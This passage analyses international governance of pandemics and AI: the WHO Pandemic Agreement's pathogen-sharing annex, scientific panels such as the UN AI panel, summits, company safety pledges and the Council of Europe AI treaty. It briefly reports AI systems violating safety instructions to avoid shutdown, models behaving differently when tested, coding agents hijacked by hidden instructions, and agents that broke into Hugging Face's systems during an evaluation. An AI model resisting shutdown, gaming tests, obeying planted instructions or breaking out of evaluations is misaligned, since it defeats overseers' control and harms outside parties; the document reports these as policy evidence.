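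The agreement covers the whole course of a pandemic. Parties must plan for disease surveillance and prevention, including for infections that pass from animals to people. They must strengthen their health services and regulators, support vaccine production in more regions, and report on their progress. They must adopt policies on attaching access conditions to public research funding. Under such conditions, a company that develops a vaccine with a state grant might have to license it to producers in poorer countries. A new supply network would help buy and deliver medical goods.

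Most of these duties come with qualifications such as "as appropriate" or "subject to the availability of resources". Some of these qualifications reflect a real shortage of money. The Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025) reports that the United States and the European Union wanted ambitious duties on surveillance, while African states worried about cost and fairness. Richer states were cautious about technology transfer, which the agreement provides for only "as mutually agreed". Third World Network, an NGO that generally supports developing countries' positions, complains that the agreement, apart from its unfinished annex, relies heavily on voluntary commitments. This is largely right, although the duty on research funding is firmer than the criticism suggests.

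Article 22 denies WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans, which weakens the case of opponents who feared a loss of sovereignty.

States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, according to the resolution published by WHO (2025). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, as MyJoyOnline reports. The resolution urges states to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurs before then.

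### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The annex is meant to settle a grievance that led Indonesia to stop sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 states responded with a scheme for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive virus samples sign contracts promising WHO vaccines or other benefits. No such scheme covered coronaviruses in 2020, and rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

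The new system would extend the exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. States would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would share what they make from them. Under Article 12 of the agreement, in the text that WHO sent to the Assembly, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access during a pandemic emergency to a target of 20% of its vaccines, medicines and tests for the disease as it produces them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

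A company making 50 million doses a month would provide 10 million to WHO, at least 5 million of them free. WHO would distribute them according to risk and need. WHO's share of world supply could be much smaller than a fifth, because the agreement leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. If participating companies made half of the world's vaccines, WHO would get a tenth of the total.

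Governments could also block exports, so the 20% is least secure when vaccines are scarcest. In spring 2021 India largely halted vaccine exports during its own wave of infections, and a contract between WHO and a company would not by itself have got those doses out of the country. The annex is supposed to help exports, but elsewhere the agreement only recognises that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate and temporary.

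### What the two sides disagree about

**Contracts.** Companies are not parties to a treaty, so WHO needs contracts to bind them. Article 12 already requires contracts for the 20%, but states disagree about how much of their content the annex should fix and when a user's obligations should begin. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. These states want enforceable obligations from the moment a user gets access. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the September 2026 round called for contracts.

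The EU and other industrialised countries reply that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow it down, burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system. This concern is reasonable for university laboratories that will never sell a vaccine, but it is a weak reason to let large manufacturers wait, because WHO loses most of its leverage once they have what they need. The influenza scheme may offer a solution, since it places much lighter obligations on research institutions than on vaccine makers.

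**Databases.** Two proposals for managing pathogen samples and data were under discussion in July 2026. Under the African states' "federated" model, samples and raw data would stay with national or regional institutions. A manufacturer would accept an access agreement with one of these institutions and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The EU's "hybrid" model would keep existing laboratories and databases and connect them through common rules, with several ways to get access. Both models include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and a permanent identifier for each sample and its sequences, so that others can trace their origin. The proposals differ on whether users should have to register and whether they may download the raw data.

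The first weeks of COVID-19 support both sides of the debate. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine without needing a sample. A registration system that delayed this by even a week would have been hard to defend. But the country that supplied the sequence had no claim on the vaccine. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports how Pakistan's delegate answered the objection that companies can find sequences elsewhere. The delegate argued that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. This is true, but it does not fully answer the objection. A virus that spreads quickly will soon be in many countries, and once one of them publishes the sequence openly, control elsewhere loses most of its value.

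The draft defines a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could spread persistently among people and cause a pandemic emergency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026, Third World Network) describes an agreement emerging in September to use both a list of known pathogens and a risk assessment for new ones. Most developed countries want the definition to say "including" these, which leaves room for more, while many developing countries want "comprised of" so that they know exactly what they must share.

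The two words matter because the percentages apply only in a pandemic emergency. For lesser emergencies, Article 12 promises "options" for access to products but gives no figures. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a lesser emergency, without committing to share products at that stage. If so, a wider definition would give developing countries more duties and little in return.

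The sides also disagree about how quickly a state should notify WHO of such a pathogen. Many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identification, and the EU fears that governments would otherwise keep quiet by claiming there was no active risk. Others want to assess the risk first, because researchers sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations that pose no immediate threat. This request is reasonable, since the outbreak rules already make notification depend on an assessment, but it would be safer with a deadline for the assessment.

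### Why the annex is late

The negotiators were due to deliver the annex to the Assembly in May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. Buder attributes the delay to persistent disagreement over central parts of the system. These parts are hard to settle separately. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that states could not accept a duty to share pathogens while developed countries resisted contracts and early benefits. Manufacturing countries want to know what access they will get before they commit their companies. Adopting the agreement first let governments announce a success in 2025, but it left the hardest exchange to a negotiation with few other issues to trade.

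The extension narrowed one dispute, because the new mandate expressly includes legally binding contracts with WHO. It also allowed a special session of the Assembly as early as the end of 2026, although negotiators thought they probably wouldn't need one.

The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who had co-chaired the final talks on the main agreement, returned as co-chair alongside Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes. Da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But chairs have good reason to sound hopeful, and nine rounds since July 2025 had not produced an agreed text. Further rounds are due in January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026),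 governments recommitted to finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027.

Even if they succeed, the agreement will not apply for some time. WHO's only earlier treaty under Article 19, the tobacco convention of 2003, needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months to enter into force. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, but it may take longer because it needs 60 ratifications.

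## Scientific panels that advise governments

Governments need some shared view of the facts before they can negotiate over a pathogen or a technology. Several international regimes rely on a standing panel of scientists to provide it. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still disagree about who should sit on theirs.

A scientific assessment is a review, for decision-makers, of what existing research shows and how certain the findings are. Researchers run new experiments and policy advisers recommend a course of action, but assessors do neither. In a negotiation, governments decide what they will accept, and evidence is only one of their considerations. For example, an experiment in which an AI model disobeys an order to shut down is research. Judging from all such experiments whether developers can control their systems is an assessment. Telling governments to license developers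 would be policy advice, and settling who issues the licences would take a negotiation.

### Who controls the text

The best-known panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses among the nominees. The authors are unpaid, and they send their drafts out for several rounds of review, first to other experts and then to governments as well. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors addressed more than 78,000 comments.

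Governments accept the long chapters without editing them, but they approve the much shorter "summary for policymakers" line by line. Delegates discuss each sentence, displayed on a screen, until nobody objects. The authors are in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments find it much harder to insert a false statement than to remove a true one.

On an independent panel, the experts alone control the text. Governments may pay for the panel, help choose its members and comment on drafts, but they cannot require changes.

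Some designs give both experts and governments a role in writing the report. While states were negotiating over a UN panel on AI, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under the scheme in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), experts would have drafted the report, and a council of governments could then have amended and approved it, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. Governments that disagreed could have added footnotes. No single state could have blocked the report, but a large group could have rewritten it. States chose a panel without such a council.

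### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need, and they may not deal with military AI.

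Governments could nominate candidates, but anyone could apply. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports that more than 2,600 people were considered. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General Guterres proposed a list of 40 for the Assembly to appoint.

This step is usually a formality, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reports that she also objected that the UN's process for choosing the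 members was opaque. Two of the panel's 40 members are American. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

Britain voted in favour and asked the members to publish rules on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. The request was sensible because a panel that no government supervises has to earn trust in some other way. The IPCC has detailed public procedures. The AI panel's account of its first report gives the number of meetings but does not explain how members settled disputes. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the report leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

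Funding is part of this problem because the panel depends on voluntary contributions. It acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic donor. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed companies it has assessed. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders cannot easily judge how serious they are. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

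### What the panel found in July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its main conclusion about safeguards is that they are falling behind the technology. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already do not (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). To avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions. The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

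Testing is meant to reveal such problems before release, but the panel found several weaknesses in it:

- Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.
- Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.
- Leading developers hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside checks them.
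- Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

The panel's clearest example of AI bringing both danger and benefit is in computer security. With help from advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker could use the same models to look for the same flaws. AI agents are also targets. Attackers who hid instructions in material that widely used coding agents read got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

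The panel was less certain about biological weapons. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous agents, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence on whether they work. Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence, it may be too late to use it.

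Although the panel is not supposed to prescribe policy, its report sometimes comes close. It states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, which is effectively a policy recommendation. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between developers and governments, a view that favours the UN, which created the panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's next annual report, which the UN describes as its first comprehensive one, is due in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The UN General Assembly may then decide whether the panel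 continues, as part of a wider review in its 2027–28 session.

### A second report with the same chair

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out five months before the UN panel's report. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England had asked for the series. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

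| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers for each cycle | 40 appointed members | A chair and more than 30 writers |
| Final say over the summary | Governments, by consensus | The members | The chair and writers |
| Scope | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI |
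| Timing | Cycles of several years | Yearly, with briefs in between | Yearly so far |

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an expert to comment on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The 29 include China but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text.

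The two reports overlap considerably. Both cover cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control, jobs and the weakness of safety tests, and neither makes formal recommendations. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, whose report cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. The reports' agreement about loss of control therefore doesn't amount to two independent confirmations.

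The two reports overlap but suit different readers. Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, partly to complement the UN's work, and devoted about 130 pages to the rest. The UN panel covered far more subjects in under 50 pages, including farming, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. A regulator deciding how to test a new model would learn more from the Safety Report. The UN report is better suited to governments without their own AI specialists, which the panel says is most of them. The duplication would be easier to defend if the UN panel relied openly on the Safety Report for the most advanced systems and used its limited time on the questions that only it covers.

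### Does government approval weaken the science?

Many people have urged the UN panel to copy the IPCC, and many others have warned against it. The usual view is that line-by-line approval gives a report political weight but makes it slower and less candid. Bengio gave a version of this view at the launch in July, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a reason to keep science and policy apart, according to the United Nations transcript.

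There is good evidence that government approval makes the summaries less candid. In Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft described human influence on the climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long argument the governments settled on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments made much larger changes to the summary on cutting emissions. They removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because several middle-income countries feared that the grouping would be used against them in climate talks. Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. All the deleted material remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

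These cases are famous because they were unusually bad. In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53% in recent reports. Summaries shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. In 2021, all governments, including oil exporters, accepted the IPCC's statement that human influence on warming is "unequivocal". The deletions in Berlin concerned comparisons between countries and how they should cooperate, subjects that governments were negotiating elsewhere.

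If the UN panel's report had needed government approval, and governments had followed that pattern, they might have kept its bluntest warnings about controlling AI. They would have been more likely to cut its figures on the concentration of power. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's largest known AI clusters and China 15%, and governments cut this kind of comparison in 2014.

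A panel can still be cautious without governments involved. Ressa said at the launch that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and described the text as the minimum they could all accept. The panel's section on elections mentions faked calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming the country. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who build it, apparently for the sake of neutrality. His criticism of the definition is reasonable, but elsewhere the panel plainly blames companies' design decisions for harm. Its September brief was also more direct than most UN documents. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel described the traditional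 model of safeguarding as "unravelling" and said that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings.

Government approval accounts for only a small part of the time the IPCC takes to produce its reports. The last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, but each approval session took only a week or two. Most of the time went on planning, writing and review. Governments can cause delay in other ways, and they spent 2024 and 2025 unable to agree on a timetable for the next set of reports. But a panel that copied everything about the IPCC except government approval would still take years.

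The AI panel was fast mainly because it did less. Ressa said that members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and they left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. The report shows signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while a later chapter gives a figure of roughly 60%, compares it with 1940 and limits it to the United States. Outside review would probably have caught this and taken a few weeks. That delay seems reasonable for an annual report, but less so for a brief on a recent incident.

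Government approval may give a panel's findings political weight, but it does not stop governments from disowning them later. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that panels lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The IPCC's history gives this some support. Its first report came out two years before the UN climate convention of 1992, and in 2015 governments asked it to study warming of 1.5°C, which suggests that they valued its judgement. But when that study came out in 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" it, two months after they had approved its summary.

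Scientific panels may not need governments to approve their summaries in order to influence policy. The panels that advise the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, write their own summaries without line-by-line government approval, and their findings have repeatedly led states to tighten the rules. The protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years using the panels' evidence, so the reports go to a meeting that can act on them. The panels don't fully explain the treaty's success, however, because the ozone problem was also easier to solve, with fewer producers and affordable substitutes.

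Governments can also be involved before the final edit. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, by Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, studies what a planned panel on drug-resistant infections could learn from the IPCC. It emphasises that who takes part in designing an assessment matters if people are to act on it. An earlier version, *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), describes the evidence, which includes interviews, a survey of authors and observation of two approval sessions in 2022. This evidence comes mostly from people close to the IPCC and cannot isolate the effect of any one procedure, but it fits the ozone case, where governments set the questions and leave the answers to the scientists.

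The United States is the government whose support would matter most for AI, and it voted against appointing the panel's members. Requiring consensus approval would have let it block or dilute the panel's summary, and it might still have rejected the result. The panel's more serious handicap is that no treaty obliges anyone to act on its findings. It reports to a dialogue that meets for up to two days a year and ends with a summary by the co-chairs.

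## Political forums on artificial intelligence

Like almost all international forums on AI, the UN dialogue that receives the AI panel's reports cannot make law. These forums produce non-binding commitments, so a government that breaks a commitment may face criticism but does not violate a treaty.

Governments can use a forum without lawmaking power to share information, for example about how to test a new model, and to get a neglected subject onto each other's agendas. They can also record pledges in public, which lets outsiders check later whether anyone kept them. Companies can make such pledges too, although they cannot join a treaty. A forum can also try out rules for a later treaty. From 1989 two UN agencies ran a voluntary scheme that let countries refuse imports of hazardous pesticides and industrial chemicals, and in 1998 states turned it into the binding Rotterdam Convention.

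### The mandate of the UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution as the scientific panel. Governments, companies, researchers and NGOs are to discuss cooperation there, so that AI serves the UN's development goals and narrows the digital gap between rich and poor countries. The Assembly listed seven subjects, starting with safe, secure and trustworthy AI and including human rights, open-source software and developing countries' shortage of computing power and skills. The Dialogue may not deal with military AI, which negotiators explicitly excluded in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

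Negotiators also removed a step that could have led to firmer commitments. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) would have started consultations on a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the next draft replaced this plan. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas". Neither outcome would be binding, but a resolution would have required governments to settle its wording and, if they disagreed, vote on it in public.

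### Two days in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) reported that six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

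Accounts of the attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. The United States took part at working level, although Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) criticises its absence. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

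The programme opened with the scientific panel's report and speeches by governments and other groups. Four thematic sessions followed, on AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in capacity between countries, safety, and human rights. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* showed the safety and human rights sessions running at the same time, so a delegation with one specialist had to choose between them.

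### Where the co-chairs saw agreement

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
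3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four mentions catastrophic harm, loss of control over AI systems, or testing before release. Yet UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), published the day before the meeting, had made avoiding such harm part of its central question, and the scientific panel presented its warnings about control on the first morning. Delegates also discussed safety in a separate session. The most likely reason for the omissions is that the co-chairs could only list points that few governments disputed. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes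 the co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The four points are the co-chairs' judgement, and governments did not adopt them. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars and published on EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights in the national statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The paper found more common ground on access to the technology, and very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security.

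Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety theme with Costa Rica's technology minister, and the two have since gone further than the summary's areas of agreement. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argues that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The co-leads also want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts by the OECD, the G7 and others. This is practical, since nobody would have to renegotiate the texts, and it would extend them to countries that had no part in writing them. But most of the texts are voluntary and would remain so if combined.

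The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Any common understandings will go to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the Dialogue. The review is due in September 2027.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also met outside the UN, at a series of summits where the host sets the theme and draws up the guest list.

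| Summit | Governments behind the main text | United States | China | New company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed | Access for government testers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Published safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | No major safety pledge |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 and the EU | Signed | Signed | Usage data and tests in more languages |

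The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain announced a government institute to test them, and the participants commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe.

The Paris statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

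Both countries rejoined the signatories at New Delhi, where the declaration included no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). That article counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. More joined within days, and the figure in the table comes from Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The declaration has seven themes, including skills, scientific discovery, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a shift "from focusing on theoretical hazards to spreading AI’s benefits".

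The number of signatories to the summit texts has roughly tripled, while the texts have covered catastrophic risk less. Part of the reason is that France and India each wanted a summit about opportunity, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. The larger membership probably also contributed, because a text that suits nearly 90 governments is unlikely to contain anything that one of them would find burdensome.

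### What became of the company pledges

The Seoul pledge is the best test of whether a non-binding commitment can change conduct, because it was specific and had a deadline. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework was to state the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Four more companies signed later.

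Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the Seoul summit. By March 2025, 12 companies had done so, according to the research organisation METR. Some of the nine additional companies would probably have published one anyway, but the public deadline is a plausible reason why so many did so within a year, several of them in the last days before the Paris summit. The other eight signatories had still not published one by March 2025, and no one penalised them.

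Companies have found it harder to keep to their safety frameworks than to publish them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety document on the model only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, which Google denied. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would not help if its rivals carried on. Companies that set their own limits can loosen them when competition is strongest, which is also when the limits matter most.

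Sixteen companies made earlier voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, on subjects such as testing and security, with similarly mixed results. An assessment of what they had publicly done by the end of 2024 found that they met, on average, about half of 30 indicators. They scored worst on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Those low scores are partly due to the method, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

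The New Delhi pledges are less demanding. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, companies promised to publish anonymised data by the next summit on how people use AI. They also promised to test their models in more languages. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage data in 2025, so the first promise required little new work from them. The language promise may matter more, partly because safeguards that work in English can fail in languages with less training data. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) credit this promise to years of research and advocacy.

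Non-binding work can also gain legal force when legislatures or treaty negotiators draw on its wording. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, made published safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. According to participants in a July 2026 expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the law's incident-reporting provisions draw partly on the *International AI Safety Report*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use a definition of an AI system based on the OECD's.

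### The network of government institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. Their technical staff test models and study how to measure risk. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these institutes, which does not include China. Members have tested the same models in several languages, partly to learn why two laboratories can get different results from the same test.

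The institutes have put the promise of access made at Bletchley into practice. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The American institute already had agreements with both companies, and it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But the institutes cannot stop a release, and developers decide how much to show them.

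The new names of the AI safety institutes reflect a change in priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Their international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes what its members can do together, and governments that disagree about regulation can still cooperate on measurement.

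### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its Hiroshima Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it issued a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Its 11 points include testing for dangerous capabilities, reporting incidents and protecting model weights.

In February 2025, the OECD launched a detailed questionnaire to track how companies apply the code, and it publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The answers make it easier to compare companies, and any false answer would be on public record. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and companies can choose not to reply.

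The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that the new version draws on additional sources of data. The leaders' texts from their summit in Évian a month later did not mention the process, although France had invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. Technical officials can keep the scheme going without their leaders' attention, but they will find it hard to persuade reluctant companies to join.

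### Military AI

The UN Dialogue excludes military uses, so governments discuss those mainly in the General Assembly's First Committee, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and at a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The summits also cover many military uses other than weapons, such as software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets.

Support for the declarations issued at summits on military AI has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Over the same period, the texts became more specific, with points on human responsibility,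 chains of command and testing. The civilian summits, by contrast, gained signatures as their texts became less demanding.

The most important promise on military AI came from a bilateral meeting in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no means of verifying compliance, and neither government has published how it applies the promise to its own command systems.

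### The treaty that binds

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature that September. Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed under President Biden.

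Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people who suffer a serious violation a way to challenge it, and consider whether some uses need a ban. The exemptions are wide:

- **Defence.** The treaty does not apply to it at all.
- **National security.** Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their security interests, though those activities must still respect international law.
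- **Research.** Systems not yet in use fall outside it, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies.** Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or deal with them by "other appropriate measures".

Much of what worries people about catastrophic risk falls into these gaps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, escaped during an evaluation, before any release. A lawyer could argue that the treaty covers such a test because it threatens human rights, but the drafters evidently had other cases in mind, such as a welfare office using an algorithm to refuse benefits.

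The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, no one had ratified it, while the Seoul pledge had already led to several company frameworks. Once in force, the convention would give courts and parliaments a firmer basis for action than the pledge does. But it binds only states, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, could stay outside it by never ratifying it.

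### The whole UN or a few capable states

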